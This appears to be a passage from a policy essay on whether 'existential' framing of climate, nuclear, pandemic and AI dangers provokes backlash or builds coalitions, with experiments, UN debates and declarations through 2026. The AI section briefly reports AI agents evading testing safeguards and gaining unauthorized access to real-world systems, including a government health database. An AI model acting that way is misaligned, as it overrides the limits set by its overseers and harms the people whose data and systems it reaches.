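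The second experiment had 45 volunteers. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to temporarily strengthen their belief in a just world, and half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of a train speeding towards a small girl and one of anxious children imitating a ticking clock. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that the first group was then 29% more sceptical than the second and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

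These large effects come from very small samples, with only 22 or 23 people in each group in the second experiment. The designs also limit what the experiments can show about alarm. Everyone in the second experiment saw the same frightening videos, so the 29% measures the effect of believing in justice, not of hearing a dire message. The first experiment had no comparison group that read an article with a neutral ending. The psychology differs from the five steps above, because these participants rejected a warning that upset them, not one that had proved false.

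Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, which made the videos, replied that strong messages still help activate people "who are already with you". He said that one of the fund's current advertisements was aimed at Congress, and that he would have taken the findings more seriously if the fund had been trying to win over sceptics.

A much larger experiment supports part of Gaby's reply and part of Feinberg and Willer's theory. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message that presented scientific facts in the style of alarming news stories. A control group read a passage from a literary text, so this study, unlike the 2011 one, could compare alarm with no climate message.

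The doom message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach, and willingness also rose among people who generally did not believe in climate change. On average, the message did not reduce belief in climate change or support for climate policy. But when Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated how the effects varied with initial belief, the message appeared to lower support for climate policy among people who started between 0 and 65 on a 100-point belief scale.

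The doom message also reduced effort. Participants could have real trees planted by completing up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and those who had read the message completed fewer pages. Fatigue may explain some of this, because the task came last and the approaches that reduced tree planting also took longest. People may also have come to think that planting a few trees was futile against so large a problem. That would be despair, and a campaigner would have to respond to it quite differently than to disbelief.

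*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) divided 51,224 participants from the same project by political ideology. The doom message lowered conservatives' support for climate policy more than liberals'. The two effects differed by 1.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper gives the effect size as a Cohen's d of 0.02; 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

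The gap's P-value was 0.033, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers looked for such a gap in all 11 approaches. Even if no real gaps existed, 11 independent tests would produce at least one P-value below 0.05 about 43% of the time (1 − 0.95¹¹). The two papers also share their data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. On this evidence, backlash among people who already have doubts is plausible but looks small.

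### "Crisis" and "emergency"

All of these studies changed the whole message. Studies of "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" changed only the label, so they are closer to the question about "existential".

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed people invented tweets under the Associated Press's name. The tweets differed only in whether they said "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and in whether they covered the effects of climate change, action against it, or both. The study had 2,333 participants, according to the New Statesman (2021).

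Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that using "climate emergency" instead of "climate change" in a news story had no effect on readers' fear, hope, belief that people could solve the problem together, support for policies or intention to take political action. Those who read "climate emergency" did find the story slightly less credible and less newsworthy.

That small loss is the best experimental evidence for the step in which speakers lose credibility. It happened even though no prediction had failed, and it did not make readers care less about the climate or support less action. A news organization might reasonably avoid "emergency" because of it, but a minister seeking votes for a climate bill would have little reason to worry.

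Feldman was surprised that the words mattered so little, and suggested to Grist that people might no longer notice them. One report had found "climate crisis" 20 times more common in 2021 than in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times more common. If she is right, people get used to a strong word before it angers them, which would be a reason to worry more about dilution than backlash. She also pointed out that a few tweets are very little exposure. Years of exposure could build support or turn some audiences away, and researchers cannot learn which from an experiment lasting a few minutes.

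Commentators who dislike alarmist language presented the study as support for their view, and at least one of them overstated its findings. Hoffman (2021), in *New Report Reveals Media's Climate Alarmism Irks Readers*, wrote that alarmist phrasing "turns people off" and makes them less engaged in environmental advocacy. The study had found no effect on engagement, and Hoffman went on to quote the sentence reporting that result.

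Other studies of labels have produced conflicting results. Grist describes a 2013 study in which college students who read about a "climate crisis" were less concerned than those who read about "climate disruption" or other terms. It also describes a 2020 experiment in Taiwan, *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, in which "crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook. Feldman and Hart looked for differences by political ideology and did not find that conservative backfire.

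The largest test of labels, *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024), compared "climate change" and "global warming" with "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "climate justice". *In messaging, consistency matters* (Bruine de Bruin and Sinatra, 2024) gives the sample as 5,137 people, representative of the American population. The newer terms drew less concern than the familiar ones and did not increase people's sense of urgency, support for policies or willingness to act.

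The newer labels seem to have done badly because they were used too little, rather than because strong language provoked a backlash. Further analysis found that people who did not know a term were generally less likely to express concern or support policies, and "climate justice", which is not alarmist, was among the terms that did badly. Linker's theory that people hear strong words too often would require the opposite pattern. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues concluded that changing the terminology in either direction is probably not the key to climate action.

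### Which studies test "existential"?

None of these experiments varied only the word "existential." Among studies of AI, Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiment comes closest. People who read headlines about existential risks came away thinking AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so the headlines did not provoke disbelief. But they had only just read the warnings, so the experiment could not test whether people stop believing such warnings after predictions fail.

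| Experiment | Did belief, concern or policy support fall? | Did the source lose credibility? | Did doubt spread to another danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Willer, dire climate messages | Yes, in very small samples | No result reported | Not tested |
| Feldman and Hart, "crisis" and "emergency" | No | Slightly, for "emergency" | Not tested |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues, doom and gloom | Policy support, among people with low to moderate belief | Not among the four outcomes | Not tested |
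| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, climate terms | Concern was lower for the newer terms | No result reported | Not tested |
| Hoes and Gilardi, AI headlines | No, belief in the danger rose | No result reported | Not tested |

The last column matters most for Trump's argument against AI warnings, which depends on doubt spreading from one danger to another. None of these experiments tested for that.

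Listeners may respond differently to "existential" than to "emergency". An emergency requires action now, and people can see whether anyone is acting. "Existential" describes how bad an outcome would be, so a speaker can use it without implying a date, and it should not lose credibility through missed deadlines unless someone adds one. But it is also a larger claim, and listeners who take it literally may find it harder to believe of climate change, where most projected harms fall well short of extinction. The climate experiments can't settle which effect is stronger.

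### Critics who accept the danger

Some of the sharpest criticism of alarmist language has come from people who want action on climate change. Mike Hulme, then director of Britain's Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research, wrote for the BBC in 2006 that "the language of catastrophe is not the language of science". He had no doubt that people were changing the climate, but he complained that campaigners, politicians and some scientists were using words the science did not support, such as "chaotic" and "irreversible", to frighten people into changing their behaviour.

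In a 2019 commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, Hulme and four colleagues argued that it was dangerous to turn the 2018 report into a political deadline, and they urged the UN's climate panel to challenge that reading openly. Trump's speech seven years later illustrates their concern very well. Hulme's 2023 book, *Climate Change Isn't Everything*, goes further and objects to what he calls "climatism", the habit of explaining wars, migration and other troubles mainly by the climate and then treating a stable climate as the most important goal. He is criticising the widening of the danger itself more than the widening of the word "existential".

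Many scientists reply that strong words are accurate. The Taiwanese study notes that growing evidence has convinced many scientists that the planet faces a climate emergency, and that the *Guardian* changed its vocabulary to describe the science better. They would say that "climate change" understates the problem, and that a scientist who softens a true statement to avoid annoying people is also misleading them. This is a good defence of "emergency", which means that delay is harmful, but a weaker defence of "existential threat to humanity", which means that the species or its future is at risk.

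In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo titled "Three tough truths about climate". He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, above all for people in the poorest countries, but that it "will not lead to humanity's demise". His main objection to the doomsday outlook was that it misdirects money. He thought it was making the climate movement concentrate too much on near-term emissions targets, and that some of the money would do more good if governments and donors spent it on health and farming in poor countries. He said much less about whether alarm provokes disbelief.

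Climate scientists objected to the choice Gates seemed to offer. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania replied that Gates had it backwards, because no threat to developing countries is greater than climate change. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University argued that warming is not a separate problem competing with poverty and disease for money, since it makes both worse. Neither objection depends on climate change ending humanity, and Gates could accept much of both and still disagree about how to divide a budget.

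Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton worried instead that opponents of climate action would misuse the memo, even though Gates had said clearly that he took the problem seriously. Trump did so about a day later, announcing on social media that he had won the war on the climate change "hoax" and that Gates had finally admitted to being "completely WRONG".

This episode counts against the hope that moderate language will prevent backlash. Gates did what Linker and Hulme recommend. He dropped the talk of doom, kept the claim that climate change is serious, and named what he wanted governments to do. Trump still reduced his statement to something cruder, this time a confession. If opponents simplify modest statements as readily as dramatic ones, speakers have less control over the second step of the mechanism than their critics suppose. Modest words may still be more accurate, and perhaps earn more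 trust from people who read the original.

### Objecting to the remedy

Perhaps Trump and others reject these warnings because they dislike the policies the speakers want. If so, softer wording would have changed little, and opponents cite failed predictions because the argument is convenient.

The American position in September 2026 fits this well. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and said that whoever masters the technology first will win (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Earlier in the speech, he boasted that his administration had worked from its first day to remove "every single unnecessary regulation" (Roll Call, *Factbase Transcripts*).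 A president with these views would have reason to oppose an international AI regulator whatever anyone had said about the climate in 2018.

Trump was also less dismissive of the danger than of the remedy. He said that every major new technology brings challenges, that "superintelligence is no exception", and that "we have to be careful". Someone who had stopped believing the warnings would have no reason to be careful. He evidently thinks that labels matter, since he wanted people to call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

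The timing of his climate policy supports the same conclusion. Trump announced his first withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in June 2017, more than a year before the report that he now blames for a false prediction. His objections have always included the policies themselves. In 2025 he called them "suicidal" (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2025, *Trump misleads about ending 7 wars, US economy, renewable energy*) and told other leaders that their countries would fail if they did not get away from the "green energy scam". He said the people behind the idea of a carbon footprint were "heading down a path of total destruction". That is an existential warning without the word "existential", so it's hard to argue that he objects to such language on principle.

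Other governments offer a rough comparison, because their leaders attended the same session and could hear the same address by Guterres. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for cooperation and strong controls on AI, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global principles and standards. The wording was the same for all of them, and their reactions followed their views on regulation. Modest wording can also meet opposition, as it did in 2021, when Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on climate that asked for little more than a report.

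Psychologists call this pattern "solution aversion". In a 2014 study, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with one of two policy responses. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the statement when the response was a tax or other government regulation, and 55% agreed when it was a free-market approach such as new green technology. That gap of 33 percentage points is far larger than any found in the experiments on "crisis" and "emergency", although it comes from one American study of one issue.

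Still, opposition to a policy can be hard to distinguish from irritation with a word. *Word of the Week*, a conservative column on language in the Washington Examiner, treats "climate emergency" as "newspeak" that editors adopted partly to suggest that the policies they prefer are necessary. A reader who agrees is objecting to the word because of the policy. When the American representative spoke of "so-called 'existential risks'" at the Security Council in 2025, he or she could likewise have been objecting to the word, to the regulation that tends to follow it, or to both.

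An experiment could test whether people object to the word or to the remedy proposed with it. Researchers would describe the same danger to everyone, calling it "existential" for half of the participants and "very serious" for the rest. Half of each group would then read a proposal for an international regulator, and the other half a proposal for a national research programme. If the word provokes backlash, "existential" should lower belief and trust even among people who read about the research programme. If people object to the remedy, belief should depend on which proposal they read and hardly at all on the adjective. If both are true, the experiment would show which matters more.

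To test whether doubt spreads from one warning to another, participants would first read either a climate warning whose deadline had passed or a similar warning without a deadline. They would then read a warning about AI, from either the same speaker or an unrelated engineer. Trump's argument implies that the missed deadline should reduce trust in the AI warning from either source. A more reasonable audience would discount it only when it came from the speaker who had been wrong.

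Such tests might also find an effect on people other than Trump. Even if the "12 years" claim had nothing to do with why he opposes climate policy, it gave him a talking point that may convince delegates or voters without firm views. A study that measured only whether committed opponents change their minds would miss this indirect harm that exaggeration could do.

Researchers could observe this outside a laboratory when the 12 years end in 2030, since politicians will certainly point out that people are still alive. They could begin now by asking a large group what they remember the 2018 report predicting, and how much they trust climate scientists and people who warn about AI. They could then ask the same people again in 2031. If backlash works as its proponents describe, trust in both groups should fall, and it should fall most among those who remembered the prediction in its crude form.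 If trust in both instead follows party loyalty, regardless of what people remembered, the failed prediction probably did not cause any decline.

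## Whether the word helps to build coalitions

People who use "existential" broadly may accept some disbelief if the word also brings them allies. Each government can read the danger it fears most into "existential threat", such as rising seas for an island state or fallout for a country near two nuclear-armed rivals. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. It tends to fail later, when the signatories have to decide what to do and find that they never agreed on a remedy.

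An invented example illustrates when a loose word would help. Suppose one group of governments wants emission cuts, another wants nuclear disarmament and a third wants tests of AI models. Each group would gain 10 units from its own measure and lose 3 units from each of the other two. A statement calling climate change, nuclear weapons and AI existential dangers requires nothing of them, so all three groups sign it. They would also sign a treaty containing all three measures, because each group would gain 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 units, and the shared word may have got them talking.

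If the other measures cost 6 units each, the treaty is worth 10 − 6 − 6 = −2 to every group, so the groups would support only the statement. Adding members can have the same effect. At a cost of 3 units per measure, a fourth group with a fourth demand cuts each group's gain to 1, and a fifth group with a fifth demand turns it into a loss of 2.

A statement can attract a long list of signatures whether or not the word "existential" helps to build coalitions. A commitment to give something up is better evidence that the word helps, provided that nothing else explains the commitment, such as a recent disaster or a very small request.

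### Climate change

The Security Council's debates on climate change show how governments can use the same word and still disagree about the remedy. Britain launched the first debate in 2007 and Germany another in 2011. Most Western governments wanted the Council to address climate change within its existing work on conflict, while the main groups of developing countries, including small island developing states, were more cautious and stressed the UN climate convention. Rasheed (2023), in *Small Island Developing States and climate securitisation in international politics*, attributes much of the deadlock to the many meanings of "security". Governments disagreed about whose security was at stake, what threatened it, who should protect it and how.

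Speaking for the island states in 2018, the Maldives said that the Council had to act where there were clear threats to "the security and survival of any country". But island states also worried that a loosely defined role for the Council could undermine cooperation elsewhere. Rasheed recommends broadening the idea of security to cover food, health and infrastructure as well as conflict. That would describe the islands' situation better, but it would add meanings to "security", which already had too many for governments to agree on a response.

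Small island states have still had more influence on climate policy than their size suggests. Tang (2025), in *Securitising Climate Change*, examines the UN climate convention, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement, and credits Pacific island states with proposing binding emission targets and securing consensus on limits to warming. Tang attributes their success to skill in promoting new norms and using UN procedure to build broad coalitions. Tang also says that they securitized climate change, whereas Arias found no such pattern in island states' General Assembly speeches. Either way, procedural skill and moral authority explain their influence at least as well as vocabulary does.

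Their most successful recent campaign sought an opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Law students at the University of the South Pacific began asking Pacific governments to pursue one in 2019. Vanuatu took up the idea, and in March 2023 the General Assembly adopted its request without a vote, with 132 co-sponsors. Governments asked what international law obliges states to do about climate change, and what the legal consequences are for states that cause significant harm.

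The judges answered unanimously on July 23, 2025. They called climate change an "urgent and existential threat" and "an existential problem of planetary proportions". They found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary law, which binds even states outside the climate treaties. A state that breaches its duties may have to end the breach and, in some circumstances, pay compensation.

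The judges used the word more than two years after the 132 governments had signed up, so it did not build this coalition. It also made little legal difference, because the duty to prevent harm begins at "significant" harm, which is far below existential harm. The court could have reached the same conclusions if it had called the threat "serious".

The modest request better explains why support was so broad. Asking for advice obliged nobody to cut emissions, and the Assembly has no veto, unlike the Security Council, which blocked the Irish and Nigerien draft in 2021. Governments that disagreed about what the law required could all want an answer, and some probably expected one that favored their position.

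The court's opinion is not binding. At the climate summit in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments could not agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly, over American objections, to seek a resolution putting the opinion into practice. Lawyers can now quote "existential" from the world's highest court, which may help island states in later cases, but that benefits people already in the coalition.

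### Nuclear weapons

The campaign that led to the nuclear ban treaty relied on a different word, "humanitarian". Governments had long discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence and the balance of power, which left countries without the weapons little to say. From about 2010, a group of governments, the Red Cross and campaigners turned the discussion to what a nuclear explosion does to people and how no country's hospitals could cope with one, subjects that any government could speak about.

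In 2012, 16 states made a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. By 2015, 159 states supported a similar statement, including Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection. They said that humanity's survival depended on nobody using the weapons again, a claim close to the strict sense of "existential".

The next step was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt on July 7, 2017. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has, and neither has Japan. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join.

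Support for the campaign fell as the obligations grew: 159 states endorsed a statement, 122 voted for a treaty, and fewer became full parties. The last drop is partly due to delay, since parliaments can take years to ratify. The governments that dropped out first were mostly those that would have had to change their defence policy. The treaty's terms are strict, but they require few changes from a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector.

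The treaty's supporters argue that it can still work by making the weapons less respectable, as earlier bans did with landmines. Opponents reply that it cannot remove any warheads while every state that owns them refuses to join. The case also suggests that a new way of describing a danger can recruit states that had not been involved. The word used here was about victims and had a fairly definite meaning, so its supporters did not need each state to read its own danger into it.

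### Pandemics

The World Health Organization's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favor, none voted against, and 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving the organization, took no part.

The word "existential" does not appear in the agreement, and the negotiators were not arguing about it. In their hardest dispute, poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and treatments in return for quickly sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria, while richer countries worried about the burden on their drug companies. Under the compromise, companies that take part would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of the relevant products during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

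Governments left the details to an annex, which they were still negotiating in 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature without the annex, and it will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Even so, negotiators had agreed on the outline of an exchange in which each side gave up something it valued, as in the worked example where the treaty is worth signing.

COVID-19 is the obvious reason so many governments took part, because it had already convinced health ministers that pandemics matter. The agreement's drafters also had to reassure governments that feared losing sovereignty, so they specified that the WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccinations. More dramatic language would probably have made those governments harder to reassure.

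### AI, from Bletchley to the Security Council

The Bletchley Declaration is the closest match to the mechanism. Governments issued it at the British AI safety summit on November 1, 2023, the day Kamala Harris gave her speech in London. It covers bias, privacy, fairness and transparency, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A government worried about discrimination could sign it as readily as one worried about losing control of AI. Twenty-eight countries signed, including the United States and China, as did the European Union.

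They promised little beyond studying the risks together, developing their own policies while cooperating "as appropriate", and meeting again. "Catastrophic" and the list of present harms may have helped to attract participants, but so did Britain's choice of whom to invite and the shock of ChatGPT a year earlier. Rivals also don't need to trust each other to promise further talks.

By September 2026 governments had actual incidents to consider as well as forecasts. Besides the July break-in at Hugging Face, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from a New York University research centre, mentions an OpenAI agent that had gained access to an Australian government health database. Australia's prime minister disclosed this on September 23, the day the Security Council met to discuss AI.

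France called the UN Security Council meeting, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and that Sam Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both described an existential risk in the researchers' sense without using the word. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told members they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone.

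The four people who briefed the Council did not agree on the main danger. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes what each of them said:

| Speaker | Danger emphasized | What he wanted on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism |
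| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI that people cannot meaningfully control | Fast, accurate reporting and classification |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Biological weapons and other misuse, and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Powerful AI in too few hands | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did |

Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July break-in, warned against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery, but like the other three, he wanted more disclosure of incidents. People can apparently agree on a remedy without agreeing on how to describe the danger. The four probably agreed because the break-in gave them all the same concrete failure to think about.

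Governments were further apart. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said countries could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the international community "must now regulate" it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure".

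China's ambassador asked for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that the Russian representative accepted that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide how. So the permanent members could nearly all agree that loss of control would be bad, but they disagreed about who should have the power to prevent it, much as they had over climate change.

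Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio also called for governments to license the most advanced AI. Licensing would be a much stronger commitment than incident reporting, and none of the permanent members' remarks in these accounts supports it.

AI rose very quickly on the UN agenda. In 2022, five delegations mentioned it in the General Debate. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) quotes the Assembly's president as saying that 128 of 194 did so in 2026, more than the number that mentioned climate change or human rights. António Guterres had included runaway AI among his three existential threats only days before the debate, too late to have shaped many of the speeches. The incidents, the industry's own alarm and four years of rapid progress are more likely causes.

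### What governments signed in autumn 2026

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. Support extended beyond the West, with signatures from the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the Council's five permanent members was an original signatory.

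The signatories called for mandatory testing of models before deployment, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. They wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and did not use the word "existential". As evidence, they cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission.

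Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals but thought they fell short. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for every country to license advanced AI, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the most dangerous work, especially AI that improves itself. A text with those demands would surely have attracted fewer than 20 governments.

The commitments made in Paris on November 9 were more specific, and the list of governments was shorter. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day's version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and no longer includes the Japanese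 firm Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories wanted immediate results.

Developers that signed committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Together the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The Council's four speakers had agreed most closely on incidents, but the signatories agreed only to recognize the value of stronger incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

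Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call were among the nine in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The comparison is rough, because President Emmanuel Macron had invited the participants and the text remained open to others. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The text names loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons as dangers, again without using the word "existential".

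Another declaration at the same Paris forum, on protecting children from AI, drew far more support. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that dozens of countries had signed up. The declaration addressed a present and ordinary harm, and no government wants to be seen opposing the protection of children. If a campaigner wants as many signatures as possible, an uncontroversial goal seems to work better than a frightening word.

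The vote on a Russian draft two weeks later shows that mild language does not guarantee agreement either. A General Assembly committee approved the draft, on the governance of AI for non-military purposes, by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the European Union, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

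Much of that draft sounds hard to oppose. One of its 13 points calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle. A Russian diplomat described the draft's message as "technology for all" and said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. Many governments evidently based their votes on who had written the text and whose influence it would increase, and a different adjective would hardly have changed that.

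The United States and China made more progress with each other. Bessent said in September that they had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and the Center on International Cooperation described the result in October as a "narrow US–China deal". The two governments that mattered most had stayed out of the September call and the Paris declaration but were willing to discuss a limited arrangement that served their own security. Amodei had recommended starting with such narrow agreements.

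Guterres was still asking for a wider coalition on November 24. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he urged the Security Council to support common baselines for advanced AI, shared methods of verifying risks and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. By early December, none of the autumn's declarations had created a binding international obligation.

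### Putting all the dangers in one campaign

Some organizations use "existential" to bring several dangers into one programme. The Elders, a group of former political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, campaign on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as existential threats. In February 2024 they and the Future of Life Institute called for "long-view leadership" on all four in an open letter.

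Although the letter bundles the risks together, a government that accepted its argument would still face four separate decisions. The Elders wanted money for the move away from fossil fuels, new talks on nuclear arms, a fair pandemic treaty and global governance of AI. Each request would go to different ministries and a different negotiation.

When the group wanted a specific treaty, it worked on one danger with partners who cared about that danger. The institute Aguirre leads reported that The Elders, six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026. Ministers there called for negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November.

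The New European Voices on Existential Risk (NEVER) network has made a fuller case for bundling. The European Leadership Network, which connects current and former officials across the continent, set it up to bring together younger specialists on nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and new technologies. In NEVER's handbook, *How to save the world*, Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues define existential risk broadly to include risks that endanger humanity as well as those that could end it. They argue that a broad definition is practical because nobody can reliably predict what would turn a catastrophe into an existential one.

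Their strongest argument is that the dangers make one another worse. An AI system could wrongly report an incoming missile attack. Melting permafrost could release old pathogens, as apparently happened with anthrax in Siberia in 2016. A nuclear war would cool the climate and could starve far more people than the explosions killed. The handbook cites a 2022 study that estimated 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. A remedy for one danger can also worsen another, since countries that turn to nuclear energy to cut emissions might use the technology for secret weapons programmes.

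These connections can reveal measures that specialists in one field would miss. The clearest example is a rule that people, never AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Guterres told the Council in November that the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe." Nuclear diplomats and AI researchers both have reasons to want such a rule, and nuclear-armed states would give up much less under it than under a ban on the weapons.

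People working on different dangers can also learn from one another's campaigns. Kinninmont and colleagues list five obstacles common to all four fields: rivalry between states, vested interests, short-term thinking, bureaucracies badly suited to the problems, and denial. A climate campaigner who has spent years facing an organized industry could have useful advice for someone trying to regulate AI companies.

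But the targets in the handbook mostly belong to separate agreements, such as the Paris Agreement on climate change, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Merging them would let a dispute in one field hold up the rest. Bundling also attracts opponents, since anyone who rejects one part has a reason to distrust the whole. Even without a formal bundle, Donald Trump used climate warnings to dismiss warnings about AI. Bundling therefore looks more useful for training people and finding links between dangers than for negotiating treaties. The NEVER project was designed for training people, with two years of funding from the MacArthur Foundation.

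### Breadth and strength compared

| Case | Support | Strength of obligation | Main absentees | "Existential" in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate question and court opinion, 2023–2025 | 132 co-sponsors; adopted without a vote | Weak: advice on existing law, not itself binding | None when the Assembly made the request | Yes, in the judges' opinion |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | 122 votes; more than 70 parties | Strong: a complete ban | Every nuclear-armed state | No |
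| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 124 votes in committee | Medium: binding once in force, with much left to national law | United States | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Very weak: study and further meetings | Countries Britain did not invite | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Weak: requests to companies and governments | All five permanent members of the Security Council | No |
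| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | Weak to medium: specific but voluntary | United States, China, Google and Meta | No |

The table partly supports the idea that agreements with broad support have weaker obligations. Both AI powers joined the Bletchley Declaration, which contains almost no obligations. The nuclear ban treaty has strict obligations, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Pandemic Agreement is the main exception, with wide support for a text that would bind its parties, though governments postponed its most contested part.

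Six cases cannot show that a word caused any of this. Five of the texts do not use "existential", which leaves almost nothing to compare. The sixth does, but it is a judicial opinion and did not need anyone beyond the judges to sign it. The Pact for the Future would add one negotiated text that uses the word. Its vague opening warning fits the mechanism, but UN declarations often contain vague warnings whether or not they use "existential".

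The cases also differ in the forum, how demanding the request was and how recently something had gone wrong, and any of these could matter more than the choice of word. Three of the six cases concern AI and involve many of the same governments, so they are not independent. The table also leaves out campaigns that used the word and attracted no support, which would be evidence against the claim that it helps to build coalitions.

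Negotiating drafts would be a better source. Researchers could look for cases where "existential" was added or removed between drafts while the obligations stayed the same, and then check which governments joined or left. They could also ask delegates what instructions they had about the word. If even a few governments had signed a demanding commitment because of it, someone at the negotiations would probably remember.
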